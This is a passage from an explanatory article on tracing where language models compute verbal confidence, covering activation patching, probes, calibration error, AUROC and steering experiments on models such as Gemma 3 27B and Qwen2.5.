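# Tracing the Components That Produce a Language Model's Confidence

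## What confidence is in a language model and what it means to trace it

A language model can answer a question and then estimate how likely its answer is to be right, but the estimate can be far off. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", to which the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers "architect". In a second step, the model has to rate its answer with a whole number from 0 to 99. Feilden was a politician, so a rating of 90 would be far too high.

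Tracing confidence means finding the parts of the network that led the model to give a confidence of 90 instead of 40. The model has about three billion parameters, and much of their arithmetic concerns other things, such as the grammar and format of the reply. To find the relevant parts, researchers copy activations, the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output, from one run of the model into another and check whether the confidence changes.

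Models often give high confidence ratings to wrong answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave an average rating of 88% across all question sets, and in a set with four levels of difficulty, their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave an average rating of 99.5% on questions about tables but got 76% of them right. One could correct such ratings without looking at the network, for example by subtracting twenty points from each. But that wouldn't show whether the rating of 90 came from some internal assessment of "architect" or from a tendency to write high numbers, which would need different remedies.

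### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words, pieces of words, or marks such as a line break), and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen2.5-3B and 62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step like this:

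$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is what attention adds, and *m* is what the MLP adds. Since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, one can ask what any single layer contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel (16 in Qwen2.5-3B). A head at one position assigns weights to the positions it has access to and brings over a weighted mix of information from their vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in that position's vector and adds a fixed vector back to it, scaled by the strength of the response.

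After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. So the model wrote 90 in the Feilden case because one token had a higher logit than the alternatives at one position. In models that write numbers digit by digit, the answer depends mostly on whether "9" or "4" has the higher logit.

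The most important rule for tracing is that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that contains, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, and the request for a confidence rating. The line break, or post-answer newline, cannot hold any information about the request, which comes later. If a confidence signal appears there, the model computed it without having read the request.

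### Three quantities called confidence

The literature uses "confidence" for at least three things, and a trace of one need not lead to the parts that produce another.

The answer probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer while producing it. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, here 0.6. The answer probability applies to one particular wording, and a model can spread its probability over several correct ones. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the example in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* of "Washington", which shares probability with longer ways of naming the same man. The answer probability also depends heavily on the text that comes before, which is why the definition includes "while producing it".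 Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and computed the answers' probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

Verbal confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues offered ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model generates this rating as text at a different position from the answer, so nothing in the architecture forces the rating to agree with the answer probability. The two mostly did not agree in Gemma 3 27B, where six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in verbal confidence. Sometimes the rating also adds nothing to what the model has already said. *What Hallucinations Have We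 Measured?* (2026) found that models almost always rated themselves near zero when they stated outright that they did not know, but gave high ratings to their wrong answers.

The last of the three comes from a probe, a small classifier outside the model that researchers train on the model's activations, here to predict whether the answer is correct. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space, called the probe direction. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an early version, a classification head that predicted whether the model would get a question right before it had proposed any answer. The model never receives a probe's output. When a probe gives 0.2 for "architect" and the model writes 90, the two numbers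 are different readouts of the same network and don't imply a contradiction inside it.

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), a hybrid measure that many later studies report. They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "True". P(True) is a self-assessment like verbal confidence, but the number comes from the token probabilities, so the model never has to write it out.

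In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict verbal confidence in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### Calibration error and AUROC

To judge any of these scores one compares them with the truth, and there are two standard ways of doing it. The calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers there:

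$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. As an example, suppose three invented models give the same five answers, three of them right, and differ only in the confidence they assign to each answer.

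| Answer | Correct | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 98% | 90% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 96% | 90% |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| 4 | no | 60% | 92% | 90% |
| 5 | no | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Model A rates every answer at 60% and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its ratings are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Model B puts all five answers in the top bin with an average rating of 94%, which is 34 points too high. But it rates every right answer above every wrong one, so a user who knew this could separate them with a threshold at 93%. Model C's fourth answer is a Feilden case. Its top bin holds three answers at 90%, of which two are right, a gap of 0.233 with weight 3/5. The answers at 60% and 20% add gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 with weight 1/5 each, for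 a total calibration error of 0.26. The AUROC compares six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer at 20% ranks below all three right answers, which gives 3 points. The wrong answer at 90% ties with two right answers, for half a point each, and ranks above the third, for none, so the total is 4 points out of 6.

Models A and B have counterparts in real data. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), one baseline method gave Llama-3.1-8B a calibration error of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.495 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but ranked correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured several confidence scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the same 195 TriviaQA answers. The model's answer probability showed the reverse pattern, with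 a calibration error of 0.230 but an AUROC of 0.852. A probe tested on questions it was not trained on reached 0.118 and 0.848. Verbal confidence was worst on both measures, at 0.497 and 0.564.

That result was poor because the model was underconfident, which is unusual. Its average rating was 28%, but its accuracy was 59%. Kumaran and colleagues, who had Qwen2.5-7B choose from their ten phrases, measured a calibration error of only 0.06, with an AUROC of 0.65. The level of verbal confidence evidently depends a good deal on how the model is asked. Ratings that are high under one prompt may not be high under another, so a trace that explains the high ratings may apply only to the first prompt.

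The scores can also diverge within a single conversation. When Tran had the user dispute the answer and propose a wrong one, the AUROC of the answer probability fell to 0.630 and that of the probe fell to 0.649. The AUROC of verbal confidence rose to 0.729, and that of P(True) stayed at about 0.86.

An intervention used to trace confidence can improve a model's calibration error without improving its AUROC. For example, lowering every rating of an overconfident model by the same amount reduces its calibration error but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Training can have a similar effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, began with models that put fewer than 5% of their ratings below one half. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for good calibration lowered its calibration error but did not raise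 its AUROC, because the model only shifted its ratings among the few values it used most often.

Verbal confidence can still be reliable. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model reached a calibration error of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956 on TriviaQA, and Anthropic's Sonnet reached 0.048 and 0.937. The test had 99 questions and DeepSeek missed about nine, so its AUROC is based on very few errors, but the gap to the small models is large. Tracing requires access to a model's activations, so Zhao and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues studied open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Their studies don't establish whether the best current models produce their ratings in the same way.

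### Where activation patching comes from

Activation patching starts from two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. In the Feilden case, one prompt contains the answer "architect" and the other "politician", with every other word the same. Suppose the model gives the first a rating of 90 and the second a rating of 40. The correct answer can get the lower rating, and Zhao and colleagues select such cases for their trace. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, but replaces the output of a single component, such as one attention head, with its output from the first run. If the rating rises from 40 towards 90, the head carries part of the difference between the two runs, and if it stays at 40, the head does not carry it, at least not alone. Repeating this for every component shows which components carry the difference.

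This reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics older than language models that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health, so part of the drug's total effect passes through the aspirin. The researchers treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as intermediate steps like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken for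 "man". Experimenters can run the same network on both prompts and combine values from the two runs, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The researchers found that much of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to factual recall in 2022 and called it causal tracing. Their example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a GPT model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the encoding of "Space Needle" to obscure the subject, then restored the original vector at one position and one layer at a time. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the original completion by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the MLP contributions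 around that location, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. The experiments on confidence use the same design, but Kumaran and colleagues corrupt the tokens of the answer instead of the subject and measure the effect on the confidence rating.

### Readable is not the same as causal

A successful probe shows that information about confidence can be read from a certain place in the network. A causal claim is stronger, because it means that changing the activations there would change the output. Information can be readable from a place that has no effect on the output, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed without affecting it.

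Vig and colleagues give two reasons why a probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Activations may contain that information by coincidence, without the model using it. A probe is also a trained system, so it can be hard to tell what the model had worked out from what the probe learned during its own training. A high AUROC doesn't rule out either problem. In the Feilden case, a probe might show that the network holds good evidence against "architect" even though the components that write the rating don't use it. Changing that evidence would then leave the rating at 90.

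Kumaran and colleagues found places that fit this description. In Gemma 3 27B, they could decode both the correctness of an answer and the upcoming confidence rating from the token right after the post-answer newline. Pushing the activations at that token towards high or low confidence did not change the rating, but the same push at the newline itself clearly moved it in both directions.

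## Setting up a trace

Tracing the 90 that Qwen2.5-3B gave "architect" takes two prompts and at least three runs of the model. The basic procedure has changed little in recent years. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability techniques to non-experts, describes much the same one as Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Applied to a confidence rating, it has six steps:

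1. Choose a confidence measure, a single number that one can compute from the model's output at the position where the rating begins.
2. Build two matched prompts that differ only in the answer, here "architect" and "politician", and check that the model rates them differently.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, the one with "architect". Record the measure and save (cache) the activations.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, the one with "politician", and record the measure again.
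5. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run and let the model compute everything after it as usual. Repeat this for every place under study, one place at a time.
6. Score each patch by how far it moves the measure from its corrupted value back to its clean value. Average the scores over many prompt pairs and lay them out as a map, for example by layer and position.

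Step 5 takes most of the computing time. Qwen2.5-3B has 576 attention heads and 36 MLPs, so patching each one once takes 612 runs per pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise patching the whole residual stream at a layer and position first, then patching heads and neurons only where that has an effect. Kumaran and colleagues did the coarse search in Gemma 3 27B at three positions and 22 of the 62 layers. They used 200 questions on which the model had given high ratings, because low ratings cannot fall much when the answer is corrupted. This search still comes to 13,200 patched runs.

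### Probability, logits, the top token or a probe

The probability of the token that the model wrote in the clean run, here the 9 of 90, is the obvious measure, but it can mislead because probabilities depend exponentially on logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the network contributes, so the same component would look unimportant in one prompt and decisive in another.

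Measuring probability also hides components that work against the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads in the model that lower the score of the right name. After corruption, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. That was too little to stand out from the variation among other heads, and the search missed one of the two. A search using the logit difference between the names found both. A model may well have components that lower its confidence rating, and a search by probability could miss them too.

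A logit difference avoids both problems. The logits are a nearly linear function of the final residual stream, so the amount each component adds to the difference between the logits for "9" and "4" barely depends on what the other components do. Taking a difference also cancels the effect of components that raise all the candidates equally, such as a head that only detects that a number comes next.

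At the usual settings, the user sees the argmax token, the one with the highest logit. Kumaran and colleagues report how often this token changes. That rate leaves out any effect too small to change the top token, so a head that closes most of the gap between "9" and "4" isn't counted, while a weaker head that closes the rest is counted as the whole cause. The rate also ignores the direction and size of a change, since a move from "Almost certain" to "Highly likely" counts as much as a move to "No chance". It works better as a final check that an intervention changes what the user sees.

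A probe's output can also serve as the measure. Researchers can read it long before the rating begins, for instance at the post-answer newline, and search for the components that produced the signal there. But a patch that changes the probe's output only shows which components contribute to the probe direction, not whether the rating changes too.

### Ratings without a single right token

In the sentence about John and Mary there are two names to compare. A rating of 90 has no such opposite, because 85 would also be high confidence and 10, 20 and 30 would all be low. Zhao and colleagues solve this by comparing two sets of numbers:

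$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z(c)$$

Here *z(c)* is the logit of the first token of the number *c* at the last position of the prompt. The high set *H* is 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low set *L* is 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, this compares 7, 8 and 9 with 0, 1, 2 and 3. (It helps that the scale ends at 99, because 100 begins with the same digit as 10.)

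It might seem enough to track the high set alone. The invented numbers below show why that would mislead.

| What an intervention does | Mean of high set | Mean of low set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Lowers every logit by 5 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Moves support from high to low numbers | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Damages the model's ability to write a rating | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In the second row the high set falls by 5, but the model's output doesn't change, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. An intervention can also lower the high set by breaking the model, which Zhao and colleagues call an inhibition trap. They argue that using the difference guards against this, since a real loss of confidence should lower the high set and raise the low one. But the last two rows have the same difference and can be distinguished only by their separate means. Heimersheim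 and Nanda warn of the same weakness in logit differences generally and recommend looking at the individual logits as well.

The two-set measure follows the ratings closely. When Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers to trivia questions with right ones, the change in the measure correlated with the change in the written rating at 0.815 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.734 in Llama-3.2-3B. The measure ignores the middle of the scale, though, so a drop from 90 to 50 may show up only in the high set.

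Kumaran and colleagues worded their ten phrases so that each begins with a different token, then took the logit of the phrase the model had originally chosen minus the mean logit of the other nine. This difference covers the whole scale, but a fall only means that the model has moved away from its original phrase. To see whether the model had become more or less confident, they also converted each phrase to a number, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely".

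### What answer logits represent

When a question has only two possible answers, the logit difference between them can serve as a confidence score. It shows how strongly the model favors one answer, but that preference might come from something unrelated to the evidence, such as a bias toward option A. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested for this possibility in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using a neuroscience framework called statistical decision confidence.

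The framework describes an observer who receives evidence Δ for one option over the other, blurred by internal noise:

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of *d* decides the choice, and its size determines how likely the choice is to be right. If the logit difference is a readout of *d*, both the difference and the choices should vary with the evidence. Among equally hard questions, answers with a larger difference should be right more often. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the difference should grow on right answers but shrink on wrong ones. It should shrink on wrong answers because strong evidence makes errors rare, and the noise that causes them usually pushes *d* only just past the boundary.

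Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of the model that accepts images, judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. A model gives identical logits for identical images, so the researchers varied irrelevant details while keeping the contrast difference the same. The size of the logit difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the contrast difference. As the evidence got stronger, the size of the logit difference rose for right answers (slope +8.08) and fell for wrong ones (slope −1.11), as the framework predicts. The same pattern appeared when the model judged sizes and shapes, and in two Gemma models and Google's Gemini Flash 3, except that the slope for wrong answers was flat in one Gemma task. It also appeared in 50,000 questions about which of two cities has more people, although Qwen got only 61.8% of those right.

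The researchers conclude that in such tasks answer logits are a readout of an internal evidence variable, from which one could in principle compute the probability of being right. They don't claim that the logits are that probability. Their tests depend only on the order of the answers, and raw strength of evidence would produce the same order. In a further test, they told Qwen to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. The model kept 12.3% of its answers, of which 99.95% were right, but 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also right. It ranked its answers very well but applied a far stricter threshold than the prompt set.

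The logit difference still predicted correctness on questions about blurred images of several objects, but it no longer shrank on wrong answers as the images got clearer. The researchers do not settle whether the framework fails there or blur is the wrong measure of the evidence. They also did not patch activations or ask for verbal confidence. Their result makes the answer logits a sensible target for tracing how the model weighs two options, but tracing the written rating still requires a measure taken from the rating's own tokens.

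### Building matched prompts

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian translation locates those that store the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one set of corrupted prompts that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content, because the two sets trace different parts of the computation.

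The Feilden prompts use the same question, format and request for a rating. If the model has a head that raises every rating regardless of the answer, that head may give the same output in both runs, and patching it will then have no effect. So the trace can find components that respond differently to "architect" and "politician", but not a general tendency to write high numbers. Finding that tendency would require prompts that differ in something else, such as the wording of the request.

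The tokens in the two prompts also need to line up by position. If one answer has two tokens and the other three, everything after the answer shifts by one place, and a patch at a given position copies the activation of a different word. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on causal localization, gives "France" and "Germany" as a good pair and "France" and "The United States of America" as a bad one. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models cope with damaged input, restricts patching to corruptions that keep the number of tokens the same. If the answers differ in length, one can still compare positions counted from the end of the prompt, where the text is identical.

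Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, show how much work this takes. They studied what models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs, with one or two small changes between versions, and made sure all four models split the changed parts into equal numbers of tokens.

One should also check that the pairs behave alike. Zhao and colleagues found that putting in the right answer sharply lowered some ratings, raised others and hardly affected the rest. Averaging over all the pairs would make opposite effects cancel out, so they selected cases in which the rating fell, and their map applies only to those.

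### Ways to corrupt the answer

The corrupted run should remove the information under study and leave everything else working. Four methods are common. All but the last change the answer's embeddings, which are the vectors that represent its tokens at the input to the first layer.

| Corruption | What replaces the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The same embeddings plus random numbers | The model never saw such input in training |
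| Zeros | Vectors of zeros | Zero has no special meaning to the model |
| Mean replacement | Average embeddings from other prompts | An average of many words is not a word |
| Swap | The tokens of another answer | Needs a comparable answer of equal length |

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps in 2023, when noise was still common because Meng and colleagues had used it in their work on factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they tested 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Patching MLPs after noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak after a swap, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together. They don't conclude that the peak is an illusion. For some arithmetic problems in another model, the swap gave the sharper result.

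They found more direct signs of trouble in the sentences about John and Mary. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" left the heads working as before, with the names reversed. Adding noise to that token instead split their attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that directs their attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disturbed other parts of the mechanism, which the patch did not repair. The strength of the noise also matters, because slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer correctly.

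The choice of which token to corrupt also changed the results. Most searches found at most one of the three heads that copy the name when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first two names. They recommend swapping in a comparable token wherever one exists, and testing several choices of which token to corrupt. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, but the advice is still in use. The benchmark used in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition in locating circuits, includes a fixed alternative input for every example.

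Zhao and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they swap in the true answer. They argue that a random or meaningless token would add signals of strange input to the difference between the runs. Kumaran and colleagues used mean replacement, with averages from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class, not to the middling rating one might expect for a neutral answer. Restoring an activation in this setup therefore undoes the difference between a high-confidence answer and something the model can't read as an answer. A position could score well because it carries the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it.

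They addressed this in a separate experiment that copied activations between different questions. Each high-confidence prompt received an activation from a low-confidence prompt and, separately, an activation from another high-confidence prompt. Both copies bring in content from another question, so any extra effect of the low-confidence activation must come from the difference in confidence. They also ran the reverse test on low-confidence prompts, and matched the pairs by length, with answers differing by less than one token on average.

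Even with two ordinary prompts, the patched run mixes activations from both and may reach a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens with many kinds of intervention. Such states are sometimes harmless, but they can also activate normally dormant pathways and still give the output the researcher expected. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the measured effect of a patch includes interactions with other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Both results favour small changes to the prompt, which keep the activations of the two runs close.

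### Recovery

To compare patches across prompts, researchers express each one as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*M* is the chosen measure, such as the two-set difference. Suppose this difference is 6.0 for "architect" and 1.0 for "politician", and patching one head raises the "politician" value to 4.0. The recovery is (4.0 − 1.0) / (6.0 − 1.0) = 0.6, so the head restores 60% of the gap between the two original values.

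Recovery is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean value. It can be negative when a component works against the clean output, and it can exceed 1 when a patch restores the helpful components but not those that oppose them. The recoveries of different patches don't have to add up to 1. An activation in layer 25 already reflects the clean activations of all earlier layers that fed into it, so patching it restores their contributions too.

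If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the formula inflates small effects. With a clean value of 1.05 and a corrupted value of 1.00, a patch that adds 0.04 has a recovery of 0.8. Abdelsalam and colleagues check for this by dropping pairs whose gap is below 0.10 logits, and repeat the check with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.25.

A patch can also score well by wiping out all preference between high and low numbers, without restoring any confidence. Suppose the clean value is 5 and the corrupted value is −5, so the corrupted prompt leads to a low rating. Such a patch moves the measure to 0, for a recovery of 0.5. Here again, one has to look at the means of the two sets separately.

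Two corners of every residual-stream map have high recovery by construction. Patching the changed tokens before the first layer amounts to giving the model the clean prompt, and patching the last position after the last layer amounts to giving it the clean output. In the study of Python programs, the median of the best recoveries was 1.01 at the changed tokens in early layers and 1.00 at the last position in late layers. It was 0.52 at the few intermediate tokens that mattered, which are where a trace can find something new.

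### Restoring and disrupting

The six steps copy clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the rating. This is called denoising. The reverse, called noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones disrupt the rating. Both names are used even when no noise is involved. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back when the rest of the input is corrupted, while noising tests whether the component is necessary when everything else is intact.

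The two can give opposite maps, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a pair of toy circuits. In both circuits, two heads, A and B, feed a later component that raises the two-set difference from 1.0 to 6.0. Either head can trigger this component in the first circuit, but the second circuit needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, in which each head contributes its own share.

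| Circuit | Corrupted run, A restored | Corrupted run, A and B restored | Clean run, A disrupted | Clean run, A and B disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Both heads needed | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each head adds 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

When either head suffices, restoring either one alone brings back the full 6.0, so a map made by restoring shows both heads. Disrupting either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough, so a map made by disrupting would leave out both. When both heads are needed, the results reverse. Restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted, but disrupting either one lowers the measure to 1.0. The two maps agree only when the heads' effects add.

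A researcher who runs both searches can therefore learn how components combine as well as which ones matter. Chen and colleagues did this for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as "both needed" if it appeared only in the disrupting search, "either suffices" if it appeared only in the restoring search, and additive if it appeared in both. The effects of removing connections matched these labels. For example, removing one of two interchangeable connections had little effect. The circuits from the combined search were more complete, in that removing them from the model hurt its performance on the task more. But on their own, they reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits found by disrupting alone. The method also requires the two searches to return circuits of similar size, since otherwise additive connections are misclassified.

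Sufficiency has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, since a component can be sufficient to restore an output while still depending on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Disrupting the head or either word shows that they are necessary too. Similarly, a late MLP that restores a rating of 90 may pass on an assessment made many layers earlier.

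## Finding the layer and token position where confidence is stored

Tracing whole positions and layers first shows where to look for individual heads later. Kumaran and colleagues did the most detailed search of this kind for confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, to find out when the model computes its rating. Suppose the prompt contains the Feilden question, the answer "architect", a line break and then the request for a rating. Under one hypothesis, which the researchers call just-in-time computation, the model starts computing confidence only at the end of the prompt, where it uses the earlier question and answer to evaluate them. Under the other, which they call cached retrieval, the model evaluates "architect" as soon as the answer ends, stores the result in the residual stream there, and retrieves it when it has to write the rating.

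The two hypotheses predict different attention patterns. If the model computes confidence on request, the important heads should attend from the end of the prompt to the question and answer. If it stores confidence first, one group of heads should gather information at the end of the answer, and another should copy it to later positions.

### Why the newline can separate the hypotheses

The main prompt first introduces a question and the answer the model gave earlier. It then presents the question, the answer, and the post-answer newline. More than a hundred tokens of instructions come next, listing the ten confidence phrases with their probability ranges. The prompt ends with the word "Confidence" and a colon, and the model produces its rating at that colon.

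Any assessment of the answer at the newline can't depend on the request that follows, because the vector there would be the same if the next line asked for a translation. The newline isn't part of the answer, and it is the first position where the input shows that the answer is complete.

This argument has two small gaps. First, the opening sentence, which comes before the newline, says that the model will see its own earlier answer, and this may already hint at a review. Second, the model reads the answer in this prompt instead of writing it. The researchers point out that a transformer computes the same vectors for text it reads as for text it writes, but this holds only if all the preceding text is the same. Here it differed, because Gemma first produced its answers under a prompt that put the confidence instructions at the start. So the experiments show what happens when the model reads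 back a finished answer, and the claim that confidence arises while it writes one is a modest extrapolation.

### Steering at single positions

The first experiment added a vector to the residual stream at one position and one layer, to see where this would move the rating. To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

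$$v = \mu(\mathcal{H}) - \mu(\mathcal{L}), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here *μ(H)* and *μ(L)* are the average activations of the high and low groups, *h* is the original activation, and *α* sets the strength and sign of the push. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector doesn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector and used strengths of 2 and 5, so the added vector was 6% or 15% as long as the one it changed. They tested it on 200 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones. The average rating was 0.55, which left room for ratings to move either way.

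Steering at the newline raised or lowered the rating depending on the sign, with the largest effects at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon also worked in both directions, but the effects peaked at layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the two control positions, which were the token directly after the newline and an earlier colon in the part of the instructions that shows how to format the rating.

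The intervention also had no effect at the first token of the answer, but it did work at the last one. The researchers left the last token out of most later experiments because changing the activation there might change either the model's assessment of the answer or which answer it is assessing. This is a sensible choice, but it means that the newline is the best-tested storage position and not necessarily the first.

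Steering can push activations into states that the model never reaches on its own. To check for this, the researchers compared steered activations with the normal variation between questions. At layer 25, the activations of two ordinary questions at the newline usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Steering at strength 2 left a similarity of 0.999 to the original activation, well inside that range. At strength 5 the similarity fell to between 0.992 and 0.994, slightly outside the range, although the paper describes all its interventions as within it. The control token moved just as far at strength 5 without changing the rating, so general damage is unlikely to explain the effect of steering. Steering at strength 1 also had an effect.

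The newline matters in earlier layers than the final colon does. The researchers take this as evidence for cached retrieval, but the order would be the same if the newline held only a copy of the answer's meaning and the model evaluated it later. If the final colon uses any information from the newline, a change at the newline can only matter before the transfer, and a change at the colon matters most after it. The layer numbers show roughly when information leaves the newline, but identifying that information requires other experiments.

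### Restoring and ablating the newline

The second experiment applied the patching search described earlier to 200 questions with high ratings. Replacing the answer with average embeddings changed the top token on every question. The researchers then restored one position and layer at a time.

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none of it (−1.4%). For example, if the average rating had fallen from 0.90 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.26. This average could come from a small rise on every question or from a full recovery on a quarter of them.

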